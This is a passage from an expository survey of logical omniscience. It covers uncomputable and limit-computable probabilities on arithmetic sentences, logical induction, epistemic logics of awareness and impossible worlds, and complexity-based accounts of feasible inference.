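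P(L and φ) + P(L and not-φ) = P(L) > 0,

so at least one of the two terms is positive. A program can't always tell whether a number that it knows only approximately is exactly 0. It therefore computes both terms more and more accurately, and accepts φ or not-φ as soon as it finds that the corresponding term is positive. If P(L) is 0.2, for example, one term must be at least 0.1, so an accuracy of 0.01 is enough.

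Let C be the resulting infinite list. C is consistent, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many sentences, and any finite part of C has positive probability. It contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0.

We can now write a program q that checks whether C contains the sentence "q outputs 0", and outputs 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. (Programs can refer to themselves by a method much like Gödel's for sentences.) If C contains the sentence, Peano arithmetic can prove from a record of the run that q outputs 1, so C also contains "q outputs 1" and is inconsistent. If C doesn't contain the sentence, Peano arithmetic can prove in the same way that q outputs 0, so C does contain it. Both cases are impossible, so no program can compute P. The argument assumes only that C is consistent. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that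 this is enough for Gödel's theorem, whereas Gödel had used a stronger assumption.

A program also cannot produce lower bounds that rise towards the correct probabilities, though it can for the universal semimeasure. P(φ) and P(not-φ) add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. The program could then compute P(φ) to any accuracy, which is impossible.

### Probabilities that a program can approach

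A program can, however, produce a series of estimates that converge to coherent probabilities. Abram Demski described such a method in 2012. The probabilities are defined by an imagined process that draws sentences at random, with shorter sentences more likely, and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept. P(φ) is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ. If not-φ is half as likely to be drawn as φ, and no other sentence bears on either of them, then P(φ) is 2/3. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later version that draws random programs instead of sentences. A program can output an infinite list of axioms, so a single draw can add a whole theory.

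No program can tell in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. To approximate Demski's probabilities, a program has to keep searching for contradictions and revise its estimates when it finds one.

Mercier and colleagues construct the probabilities without random draws. They start with the theorems of Peano arithmetic, go through the sentences in order, and add each one unless the list so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. Every sentence on the final list gets probability 1 and every other sentence gets 0. A program can approximate the list by treating each sentence as acceptable until it finds a refutation. Its decisions about the first ten sentences change at most 1,023 times, because there are 1,024 combinations of decisions and the program never returns to one it has abandoned. But no program can determine in general when the last change has happened.

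Evidence can't change probabilities of 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues then average several such lists. They might give weight 0.5 to a list that starts with "toss 1 lands heads" and 0.5 to one that starts with "toss 1 lands tails". The resulting probabilities are arithmetically definable but still not computable. Mercier and colleagues find them unsatisfactory because finite beings never know how close their current estimate is. They suggest looking for a computable function that starts with less logic built in and can learn more, perhaps by using impossible worlds. They don't cite logical induction, which already offered computable credences of this kind, though it too lacks useful bounds on the error.

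### Why the estimates can't also satisfy Gaifman

Demski's probabilities don't satisfy the Gaifman condition. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues showed that there are probabilities that satisfy it and also avoid dogmatism, so that someone could become nearly certain of a universal law from its instances. Such probabilities exist even for higher-order logic, which can also express claims about all properties or collections. But Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable series of estimates converges to them.

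More generally, Garrabrant and colleagues state that desiderata 1, 2 and 13 conflict. No method can be computable, coherent in the limit, and certain in the limit of every true general claim whose instances a program can check one by one, as it can for Goldbach's conjecture. One way to prove this is to give the program q from the last proof an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

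Suppose a program computes credences P_n(φ) for each day n, and they converge to coherent credences P_∞(φ). With the oracle, q can calculate these limits. To find P_∞(φ) to within 0.01, q uses the oracle to check, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whether a search for a later credence more than 0.01 away from P_n(φ) would ever succeed. Because the credences converge, the answer is eventually no, and that day's credence is close enough. So q can build a complete, consistent list C from P_∞, just as before. It then outputs 1 if C contains the sentence "q outputs 0", and 0 otherwise.

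A record of q's run now includes the oracle's answers. If the oracle answers that a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove it by following the program's steps until it halts. If the oracle answers that a program never halts, Peano arithmetic may be unable to prove it. But this answer is a universal claim, that for every n the program is still running after n steps. P_∞ gives probability 1 to every true claim of this kind, so C contains it. C therefore contains everything needed to derive q's actual output, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

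Will Sawin and Demski obtained a stronger result in July 2013. Assuming only some plausible coherence properties, they showed that if computable estimates approach 1 for every true universal claim with checkable instances, those estimates must approach values arbitrarily close to 0 for some short true claims of the form "for every m there is an n such that …". Goldbach's conjecture is a claim of the first kind, and the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes is of the second. *New report* (2014), published by MIRI, where Garrabrant and his co-authors worked, summarises the result.

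### Gaifman's local probabilities

Gaifman later proposed local probabilities for reasoning by people who can't carry out every deduction (*Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, 2004). These probabilities cover only a finite set of sentences and their combinations, and they have to be coherent only with respect to the implications that a limited system of deduction can establish.

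For the 10^100th digit of pi, the set could contain the ten sentences that give its possible values, together with the fact that exactly one of them is true. A credence of 1/10 in each of the ten is then coherent. Elga and Rayo's argument about small steps is also less of a problem here, because the obvious steps from the axioms to the true digit can't force the credences to 0 or 1 if the set leaves those steps out.

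Local probabilities are also useful for randomised tests of whether a number is prime, including those by Michael Rabin and by Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen, which Gaifman cites. For a thousand-digit number N that has not been tested for divisibility, Yuan suggests a credence of about 1/ln N, or about 1 in 2,300, that it is prime. In each round of Rabin's test, a computer picks a number at random and uses it in a calculation on N. A prime always passes, while a composite number passes with probability at most 1/4, so the probability that a composite passes twenty rounds is less than one in a trillion. If N passes all twenty, then by Bayes' theorem the credence that it is composite falls to less than one in 400 million.

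This calculation involves only 21 sentences: "N is prime" and the results of the twenty rounds. It would be impossible with credences that were coherent for all of arithmetic, because they would have given "N is prime" probability 0 or 1 before the test began.

However, someone has to choose the set of sentences, and a different choice may bring in implications that make the same credences incoherent. Local coherence also permits a baseless credence of 0.98 in one value of the remote digit, as Hacking's and Garber's rules do.

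### What logical induction gives up

The table compares logical induction with the proposals in this section.

| | Coherent for all of arithmetic? | Gaifman condition? | Can a program compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaifman and Snir | Yes | Yes | No, and no formula defines it |
| Hutter and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, not even as a limit |
| Demski | Yes | No | Only as a limit |
| Mercier and colleagues | Yes | No | Only as a limit |
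| Gaifman's local probabilities | No, only within a finite set | Doesn't apply | Yes, for suitable choices |
| Logical inductor, on one day | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |
| Logical inductor, in the limit | Yes | No | Only as a limit |

The effect of the missing condition depends on whether a universal claim has a proof. In a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, the price of Goldbach's conjecture will converge to $1 if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture and to $0 if the conjecture is false. If it is true but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, the price will settle strictly between $0 and $1, as it does for the consistency of Peano arithmetic. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine this limit, which could be 90 cents or 10 cents.

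Suppose in this last case the price settles at 70 cents. A trader might check more and more even numbers, find no counterexample, and buy a share of the conjecture every day. But there is always a plausible world in which the conjecture is false. After 1,000 days the trader would have lost about $700 in that world, and its possible loss would keep growing without limit, so this doesn't count as exploitation. If the trader stopped buying at some point, its possible loss would be limited, but so would its possible gain.

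The inductor still learns about the conjecture's instances. Let φ_n be the claim that every even number from 4 up to Ack(n, n) is the sum of two primes, where Ack is the Ackermann function from the example about pi. If the conjecture is true, each φ_n is a theorem, so the probability the inductor gives φ_n on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The 30% probability it still gives to the full conjecture being false then corresponds to models with a nonstandard counterexample. Similarly, an inductor that receives a report of heads for every toss of a coin learns to expect heads on the nth toss by day n, but the probability it gives to "every toss lands heads" may never approach 1.

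So the loss matters little to someone who needs Goldbach's conjecture only for numbers up to some limit, at least once the inductor has learned the pattern. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to know whether the conjecture is true of every number, because no amount of checking will bring the price close to $1. Stronger axioms might help, since standard set theory proves some universal claims about numbers that Peano arithmetic can't. But by Gödel's theorem, any consistent theory of this kind whose axioms a program can list leaves some true universal claims unproved, and a logical inductor over that theory will never become certain of them.

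## Epistemic logic: limiting what an agent knows

Gaifman's local probabilities cover only some sentences and some deductions. Epistemic logicians have tried similar restrictions on knowledge, because under the standard definition agents know far too much. That definition goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, credit the same book with first identifying the problem of logical omniscience.

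Under this definition, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose Alice has tossed a coin but hasn't seen how it landed, and has never checked whether 1,000,009 is prime. She considers two worlds possible, one with heads and one with tails. "The coin landed heads" is true in only one of them, so she doesn't know it. But 1,000,009 is 293 × 3,413, and arithmetic is the same in both worlds, so "1,000,009 is composite" is true in both, and by the definition Alice knows it.

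Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, state the definition for a set W of possible worlds and a subset W′ that the agent considers possible:

Kφ is true if and only if φ is true in every world in W′.

Here Kφ means "the agent knows φ". If the agent knows φ and knows "if φ then ψ", both are true in every world in W′. Each of these worlds obeys the laws of logic, so ψ is true in all of them, and the agent knows ψ. Repeating this argument shows that the agent's knowledge is closed under consequence, however long the derivation. The agent also knows every tautology, because tautologies are true in all possible worlds.

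### Lists, awareness and frames of mind

The simplest repair gives each world w a list of sentences, and makes Kφ true in w if and only if φ is on the list. Alice's list could include "the coin landed heads or tails" and omit "1,000,009 is composite". But it could also include "1,000,009 is prime", which is false. A list records what somebody knows, but we can't use it to infer what else they know.

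In 1987 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter condition for knowledge, in which each world has an awareness set of sentences. Kφ is true in w if and only if φ is true in every world in W′ and belongs to the awareness set of w. A sentence that meets only the first requirement is implicit knowledge, and one that meets both is explicit knowledge. If the awareness set omits "1,000,009 is composite", Alice knows that sentence only implicitly.

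A natural way to choose the set is to start with the simple sentences that the agent can think of, then add every sentence built from them. According to Halpern and Pucella, the standard economic models of unawareness all work like this. The method suits someone who has never heard of composite numbers. But Alice has heard of them, so "1,000,009 is composite" would be in her set, and in the model she would know it. To describe her correctly, we have to remove the sentence by hand, even if she is thinking about it.

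*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) proposes a narrower kind of explicit knowledge, for which awareness and implicit knowledge are necessary but not sufficient. Agents can then know a sentence without knowing its logical equivalents. They still have perfect introspection, which the paper acknowledges may be too strong an assumption for people.

Fagin and Halpern also proposed a logic of local reasoning, where an agent has several frames of mind, each with its own set of worlds. The agent believes φ if φ is true in every world of at least one frame. Let p be "my train leaves at nine" and q be "I have to leave home by eight". In one frame, Alice considers two worlds where p is true, but q is true in only one of them. In another, she considers one world where p and q are both true and one where both are false. She believes p in the first frame and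 "if p then q" in the second, but she believes q in neither. Elga and Rayo's account of fragmented credences uses a similar idea.

Local reasoning prevents agents only from combining premises across frames. If φ alone implies ψ, then ψ is true throughout any frame where φ is. Since 1,000,009 is composite in every possible world, Alice still believes it is composite.

### Knowing what an algorithm can find

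In 1994 Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi defined knowledge in terms of computation. Their agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and Kφ is true if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. Suppose Alice's algorithm divides a number by every prime below 100. It returns "?" for "1,000,009 is composite", because the number's smallest prime factor is 293. An algorithm that tried the first 62 primes would reach 293 and return "Yes".

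This approach works well in computer security. In a standard model by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, an attacker can split intercepted messages into parts and decrypt those for which he has the key, but he cannot break the encryption. Halpern and Pucella use a search through these operations as the attacker's knowledge algorithm. He knows a message if the search can extract it from what he has intercepted.

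The difficulty is that someone has to specify the algorithm. Suppose Alice wants to know whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has read her message, but doesn't know how Eve breaks codes. Halpern and Pucella suggest using awareness here instead. Alice considers some worlds where Eve is aware of the message and others where she isn't, and assigns probabilities to them.

### Impossible worlds

Lists, awareness sets and algorithms can all stop Alice from knowing that 1,000,009 is composite. But her two possible worlds stay the same, and the number is composite in both, so nothing in these models represents her thought that it might be prime.

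In papers published in 1975, Hintikka and Veikko Rantala proposed letting agents consider impossible worlds. The truth condition for Kφ stays the same, but W′ may now contain worlds outside W. Each of these has its own set of true sentences, and the set need not obey any law of logic. Alice can then consider four worlds, since the coin may be heads or tails and the number prime or composite. "1,000,009 is composite" is false in two of them, so she doesn't know it.

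It is harder to decide which impossible worlds to include. Rantala's urn models interpret "every" and "some" as draws from an urn whose contents may change between draws. A sentence with many nested quantifiers can then be true even though logic rules it out. Halpern and Pucella object that this doesn't produce the worlds for a simple case like Alice's. They suggest starting from an incomplete description. If Alice cares whether each of ten numbers is prime, she can consider all 1,024 combinations, of which only one is possible. Settling one number by calculation halves the total. A quick test can remove the obviously impossible worlds, such as those where 3 is composite, but keep those where 2^24,036,583 − 1 is composite. (This number has more than seven million digits and is prime.)

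Impossible worlds can also arise from rules that nobody has checked against each other. In another of their examples, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty to. In a world where some woman is both a student and a member of the faculty, she is both permitted and forbidden to play. Someone who builds worlds by applying the rules one at a time may not notice. (Economists have used impossible states in theories of choice too.)

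### How probability separates the approaches

Halpern and Pucella review the known result that lists, awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds can all describe the same states of knowledge. For any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model where the agent knows exactly those sentences. For example, to model an agent who knows only "1,000,009 is prime" and "1,000,009 is not prime", we can put both sentences on a list, choose an algorithm that returns "Yes" only for these two, or let the agent consider a single impossible world where only these two are true.

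No possible world makes both sentences true, so in the awareness model we let the agent consider no worlds at all. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds the agent considers, and the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. Awareness models are so flexible that no general law of knowledge holds in all of them, not even the law that agents know what they know.

The approaches differ once we require agents to consider at least one possible world. Agents then can't know both a sentence and its negation in either the awareness or the impossible-worlds approach. With impossible worlds, an agent who knows that she knows φ must also know φ, but with awareness she may not. Her awareness set in the actual world can differ from those in the worlds she considers, so she can be wrong about what she is aware of.

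Probability makes a bigger difference. About 27% of the numbers near a million that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime. Alice can quickly see that 1,000,009 is one of these numbers, so 27% is a sensible credence for her. With impossible worlds, we can represent it like this:

| Coin | 1,000,009 | Is the world possible? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Composite | Yes | 0.365 |
| Tails | Composite | Yes | 0.365 |
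| Heads | Prime | No | 0.135 |
| Tails | Prime | No | 0.135 |

An awareness model has only the first two rows, so "1,000,009 is composite" has probability 1 whatever the awareness set contains. Halpern and Pucella show that all the usual axioms of probability hold in such models. Limited awareness can stop Alice from knowing her probabilities, but it doesn't change them. Lists and algorithms don't change her probabilities either, since they determine knowledge without using worlds or probabilities.

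If impossible worlds are allowed, the probabilities of sentences need only lie between 0 and 1. Suppose Alice gives probability 0.1 to a world where the number is both prime and not prime, and 0.9 to worlds where it is exactly one of the two. Her credences in "the number is prime" and "the number is not prime" then add up to 1.1. The probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1, and her credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true, as in Pettigrew's norm. But Pettigrew also limits which worlds she may include.

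### Topics and budgets

Some recent work restricts closure by subject matter. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) treat the content of a sentence as its truth conditions together with its topic. Kubyshkina and Petrolo apply this idea to ignorance. In one of their logics, an agent is ignorant of whether φ is true if φ is true in some of the worlds she considers and false in others, or if she doesn't grasp φ's topic.

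Their example, adapted from Robert Stalnaker, is William III, who was king of England in the 1690s. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". The sentence "p, and either q or not q" is logically equivalent to p. If p is true in every world William considers, he isn't ignorant about p, but he is ignorant about the longer sentence because he has no concept of nuclear war.

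This doesn't help with Alice, who understands what a composite number is. Under one of the logic's rules, anyone who grasps a theorem's topic is not ignorant of the theorem. The approach can explain why someone doesn't understand a question, but not why they haven't worked out the answer.

*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches costs to evidence. In one example, robots use battery power as they explore a network. If one observation uses 3 units and another uses 5, then 8 units are enough for both, but a robot with 5 units may be able to make either observation but not both. Knowledge also depends on a second budget, for finding counterevidence. A claim counts as known if the first budget is enough to obtain true evidence for it that is consistent with everything that could be obtained within the second budget.

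Majer and colleagues don't assume that evidence for a tautology takes no resources, since a mathematical proof can take a lot of work. But in their logic, if φ provably implies ψ, any budget that is enough to get evidence for φ is also enough to get evidence for ψ. Every sentence implies every tautology, so a budget that is enough for any sentence is enough for every tautology. A tautology that takes a thousand pages to prove therefore needs no larger a budget than "heads or not heads".

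### Knowledge that grows step by step

In the 1990s Ho Ngoc Duc argued that weakening the laws of knowledge was the wrong response, because it gives up too much of what we ordinarily mean by knowledge. He proposed to keep the laws but add the effort of reasoning to them. If β follows from α by applying rules R₁ to Rₙ in order, then

Kα ⇒ ⟨R₁; R₂; …; Rₙ⟩ Kβ.

The part in angle brackets means "after the agent applies these rules". An agent who knows α may not know β now, but will know it after working through the proof.

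In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper combine this idea with impossible worlds. Suppose Alice believes that it is snowing and that if it is snowing, it is cold. Both of the two worlds she considers contain these sentences, but only one contains "it is cold", so she doesn't yet believe that it is cold. One step of modus ponens adds the sentence to the other world, so she then believes it. They later built their theory of credences in the same way.

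Like that theory, the model counts the steps in a derivation but not the search for it. Algorithmic knowledge also counts the search, including the 61 other primes that Alice's algorithm tries before it finds 293.

*Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024) models how knowledge changes when agents must spend resources to acquire information.

### Too much closure or too little

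Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, argues that we can't expect a limited agent's knowledge to be closed under any rule except the trivial one that takes φ to φ. But he thinks we should expect some competence. For example, people who know that it is snowing, and that it is cold whenever it snows, can usually work out that it is cold.

It is hard to satisfy both demands. As Eells pointed out about modus ponens, closure under even one useful rule can lead to remote consequences. Local reasoning, topics and budgets all keep enough closure to give Alice too much knowledge of logic or arithmetic. Without any closure, a model can describe an agent who believes an arbitrary list of contradictions. Skipper and Bjerring raise the same two problems for proposals about credences, and Dogramaci raises the second, objecting that some norms permit any credences at all.

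In the dynamic accounts, competence is an ability. Alice's knowledge today need not be closed under anything, as long as she could extend it by reasoning. These accounts satisfy both of Rasmussen's demands but, like Skipper and Bjerring's theory of credences, never require her to draw a conclusion.

Another reply, which Halpern and Pucella's discussion suggests, is that the user, not the logic, is supposed to supply the constraints, by explaining where the awareness set, the algorithm or the impossible worlds come from. The rules for the attacker do this well, and they yield definite predictions about which messages he can read. This defence seems fair when we are describing a particular machine or person. It is less useful when we want to know what someone ought to believe about an unsolved problem, because then nobody has given us the algorithm.

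Hawke and colleagues instead keep some closure rules and reject others. They explain their choices by noting that sentences have topics, that knowledge is fragmented, and that new information can defeat what someone has learned.

### Knowledge operators and market prices

Epistemic logic describes what a reasoner knows at a given stage, but it doesn't determine how confident she should be before she has a proof. For example, the impossible-worlds model can represent Alice's 27% credence that 1,000,009 is prime, but it can represent a 99% credence equally well.

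Logical induction is stricter over a long series of numbers, though not for one number on one day. Programs can test in polynomial time whether a number is prime, so if an efficient program supplies a new n-digit number on day n, a logical inductor must eventually get right whether the numbers are prime, as with the products of binary numbers.

But a logical inductor's prices don't show how it reasons. The price of "1,000,009 is composite" might rise from 73 cents to 99 with no identifiable inference behind it, whereas in the algorithmic model we can point to the 62nd division. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is "not very transparent", and leave open whether someone could find clearer principles for individual updates.

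Epistemic logic can also describe several agents who reason about one another, as in "Alice knows that Bob doesn't know the key". The logical induction criterion applies to one market at a time. A logical inductor can have credences about another program's output, but the criterion doesn't cover what two reasoners should learn from each other.

Even for a single reasoner, the two approaches handle self-knowledge differently. Hintikka adds a symbol, K, to the language. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own code, so "my price for φ today is above 90 cents" is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic.

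All-or-nothing knowledge would lead to a paradox in such a language, as David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960. Let κ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent doesn't know κ". If the agent knew κ, κ would be true, since nobody can know a falsehood, so the agent wouldn't know it. Hence the agent doesn't know κ, which makes κ true. But the agent can follow this proof too, and would then know κ. Hintikka's logic avoids the paradox because κ can't be formed in its language. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid it by using probabilities, which can settle at a value between 0 and 1.

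A similar difficulty affects the law Kφ ⇒ φ, which epistemic logicians usually assume because knowledge has to be true. Suppose a reasoner could prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" for every φ. It could then prove its own consistency by taking φ to be a contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent reasoner can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues replace proof with high confidence, which leads to the self-trust property described earlier.

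In Hintikka's logic, a reasoner who knows something immediately knows that she knows it, whereas a logical inductor has to learn what its own prices are.

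## Minimal rationality and feasible inference

People can't draw every consequence of their beliefs, but we expect them to draw some. In *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Cherniak (1981) asked how many a creature must draw before we can say it has beliefs at all. He expanded the paper into a book in 1986. Computer scientists ask a related question, what a reasoner can work out in a reasonable time, and they usually take that to mean polynomial time. Logical induction applies this limit only to the traders.

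### Some inferences, but not all

Cherniak starts from the fact that we predict people's actions from their beliefs and desires. Suppose someone lives below a dam, believes the dam will break if it rains, and believes it is raining. We expect them to leave. If they never combined these two beliefs, or drew any other useful conclusion from what they supposedly believed, we would have no reason to say they had the beliefs. But if we required them to draw every useful conclusion, we could never ascribe beliefs to anyone, because people have limited time and memory.

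Cherniak therefore proposes that an agent with beliefs and desires must make "some but not necessarily all" of the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate. An inference is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, making it would help the agent get what it wants. The agent must also remove some inconsistencies in its beliefs, but need not remove all of them.

This is a condition for having beliefs, and Cherniak uses a higher standard to decide whether someone is reasoning as they should. His paper ranks several standards, from the most demanding to the least:

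| Standard | What the agent must infer | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure | Everything that follows | Not inferring "p and p" from p |
| Ideal rationality | Every consequence that seems useful | Not finding a very hard proof that would win a prize |
| Pragmatic rationality | Every consequence that seems useful and is feasible to draw | Forgetting, on one occasion, to combine the beliefs about the dam |
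| Minimal rationality | Some of these consequences | Never drawing a useful conclusion |
| Assent | Nothing | None |

In Hintikka's epistemic logic, an agent's knowledge is deductively closed, so the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Cherniak thinks it would be irrational even to aim for this, since someone who spent the day deducing "p and p", "(p and p) and p" and so on would have no time left to escape from danger. People also can't choose every inference by reasoning about whether it is worth making, because they would first have to choose whether to do that reasoning. Cherniak suggests that people make most of these choices through habit and unconscious mechanisms.

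Daniel Dennett had asked what could guide our choice of a standard if we settle for less than perfection. Cherniak answers that it depends on the particular creature's psychology. Most people can easily infer "if not q then not p" from "if p then q", but find it much harder to infer "if everything is F then everything is G" from "there is an x such that, for every y, if x is F then y is G", although this is also valid. Memory matters too. Someone thinking both "I am playing the trumpet" and "if I play the trumpet, the landlord will be angry" should see what follows, but missing it is more excusable if they have only one of the beliefs in mind.

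This works well for people, whose abilities we can study, but it is less clear whether psychology alone can set the standard for every possible creature. Cherniak's 1981 paper leaves open whether there is any inference, such as modus ponens, that every creature with beliefs must be able to make. *The Universality of Logic* argues that some logical abilities are universal, so a theory that ranked them as too difficult for some creature could not be describing a rational creature.

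### A truth table for 138 beliefs

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how long it would take to check a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table. He imagined a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, which is about 3.3 × 10^−24 seconds if the proton is 10^−13 centimetres wide. (The paper gives 2.9 × 10^−23 seconds, but this is a slip that doesn't affect the result.) He took the universe to be 20 billion years old, or about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds. The computer could then have checked

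6.3 × 10^17 / (3.3 × 10^−24) ≈ 1.9 × 10^41 rows

since the big bang. A truth table for 138 independent propositions has 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41, so the computer would still not have finished. Cherniak's rough estimate of an adult's store of general facts is 100,000 items.

With more accurate figures for the age of the universe (13.8 billion years) and the width of a proton (1.7 × 10^−13 centimetres), the largest table the computer could finish falls only from 137 propositions to 135. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more propositions, because each one doubles the size of the table.

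However, the calculation shows only that truth tables are a bad method. The 137 sentences "if A_1 then A_2", "if A_2 then A_3" and so on up to "if A_137 then A_138" involve 138 propositions, but we can see immediately that they are consistent, because they are all true if every proposition is true. Other cases are hard even for much better methods. A long propositional formula can state that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. A person who understands what it means can see that this is impossible, but for large classes of algorithms, the number of steps needed to refute such formulas grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

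The difficulty is worse in first-order logic, because Alonzo Church proved that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of what this implies for theories that treat people as perfect logicians. Defenders of those theories often compare them with the physics of ideal gases, but he thinks a better comparison is often the theory of phlogiston, an imaginary substance that chemists once used to explain burning. In *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, Hooker (1994) responds to Cherniak by distinguishing reversible idealisations, which only simplify quantities, from irreversible ones. Perfect consistency in propositional logic might be a reversible idealisation, since more computing time brings a reasoner closer to it. Perfect knowledge of what follows in first-order logic seems different,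 because no program has it, however fast it runs.

### Why coherence is hard to check

Besides consistency, probabilism requires the reasoner's credences to fit together. Two classes of problems help describe how hard this is to check. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard, as with a large Sudoku. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. One NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether a propositional sentence is true in any row of its truth table.

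Checking whether credences in a list of propositional sentences are coherent is also NP-complete. A program that could check coherence quickly could also solve satisfiability quickly, because credence 1 in a sentence is coherent exactly when the sentence is true in some row of its truth table.

Deciding whether credences are coherent is also in NP. Coherent credences are a weighted average of the truth values in different rows of the truth table, as in Pettigrew's norm. By a theorem of the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory, an average that covers k sentences never needs more than k + 1 rows. Someone with coherent credences in 20 sentences can therefore prove that they are coherent by listing at most 21 rows and their weights, even if the sentences involve 138 propositions and the full table has 3.5 × 10^41 rows. The weights can be fractions short enough for a program to check quickly.

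Even when credences are incoherent, there may be no short proof that they are. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that a bookmaker has a Dutch book against them, and the list of bets can be short. But to be sure of a profit, the bookmaker has to know that the bets make money in every row of the truth table.

If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time program can check coherence in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the question of whether they differ among the field's open problems. The logical induction algorithm has a similar difficulty, because to enforce a trader's budget it has to find the trader's worst loss across all plausible worlds.

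### Knowing and being able to answer

In 1987 the logician Rohit Parikh proposed, roughly, that an agent knows a sentence if, when someone asks about it, one of the agent's procedures returns "yes" within the available time and memory. Halpern, Moses and Vardi define algorithmic knowledge similarly.

This partly fits the way people talk about knowledge. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) observe that most people who can say whether 12 is prime will also say they have long known the answer, even if they have never considered the question. Most people have to think about whether 97 is prime, and the longer they take, the less likely they are to say they knew it all along.

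Parikh's proposal needs a limit on how much work an answer can take. Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, make this limit depend on the length of the knowledge claim. They give two tests for whether an agent avoids logical omniscience. In the weaker test, whenever "F is known" is a valid claim in the agent's logic, F must have a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that claim. In the stronger test, a program must also be able to find such a proof in polynomial time.

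Standard epistemic logic very probably fails both tests. Its claim KF is only one symbol longer than F, so if it passed the weaker test, every tautology would have a proof of polynomial length, which most computer scientists think is impossible. If it passed the stronger test, P would equal NP.

Artemov and Kuznets prefer justification logic, where a claim has the form t:F, meaning "t is a justification for F". If s justifies "if it rains, the dam will break" and t justifies "it is raining", then s·t justifies "the dam will break". A conclusion that takes a thousand steps needs a long justification, so the knowledge claim is long too, and a program can use the justification to construct a proof. If the claim also lists the axioms the justification uses, these logics pass both tests. In the proof system that Artemov and Kuznets build for the stronger test, the claim itself serves as the proof.

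This solves the problem partly by changing what counts as a claim to knowledge. Every theorem of the logic still has some justification, so the agent knows every theorem in a long enough form. Artemov and Kuznets acknowledge that finding a claim t:F may be infeasible given only F. Someone who wants to bet on the 10^100th digit of pi likewise has the question but no justification for any answer.

### The case for polynomial time

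Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, defends polynomial time as the boundary of feasible inference. He discusses an example of Robert Stalnaker's. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, because 43 × 37 = 40² − 3². They would struggle if asked for the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer contains the same information, so it is unclear whether they know the factors.

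Aaronson suggests judging knowledge by infinite families of questions. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while the best factoring method he cites takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps. A person may therefore know how to answer every multiplication question without knowing how to answer every factoring question.

Polynomial time is a convenient boundary because it hardly depends on the details of the computer, and because a polynomial-time program that calls another one still runs in polynomial time. In 1965 Alan Cobham defined the polynomial-time functions without mentioning computers or running times. His definition starts with simple operations like addition and multiplication and adds every function that certain rules can build from them. Under one rule, if f and g are efficiently computable, so is f(g(x)). Aaronson concludes that we can treat knowing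 how to compute as closed under reasonable rules without making anyone omniscient.

But the rules have to limit repetition. Squaring a number roughly doubles its number of digits, so squaring it n times multiplies the number of digits by about 2^n. Cobham's rules prevent this growth by allowing repetition only for functions whose outputs are no longer than their inputs, and only for a polynomial number of steps. Repeated squaring is like Elga and Rayo's problem with small steps, since each squaring is easy but a long series of them is not.

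Aaronson discusses other difficulties himself. One is that a single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard for people as a question about large numbers, but easy as a question about large numbers that end in 0. Another is that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60, and any fixed number counts as polynomial. The boundary can therefore explain why nobody plays perfect chess on boards of every size, but not why nobody plays it on an ordinary board. Aaronson replies that such extreme cases are rare in practice, but he doesn't think complexity theory has come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

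He also admits that a polynomial can be enormous. A program that takes n^10,000 steps counts as efficient, while one that takes 1.00000001^n steps does not. At n = 1,000, the first needs 10^30,000 steps and the second needs about one. The first is slower for every n from 2 to about 31 trillion.

### A limit on the traders only

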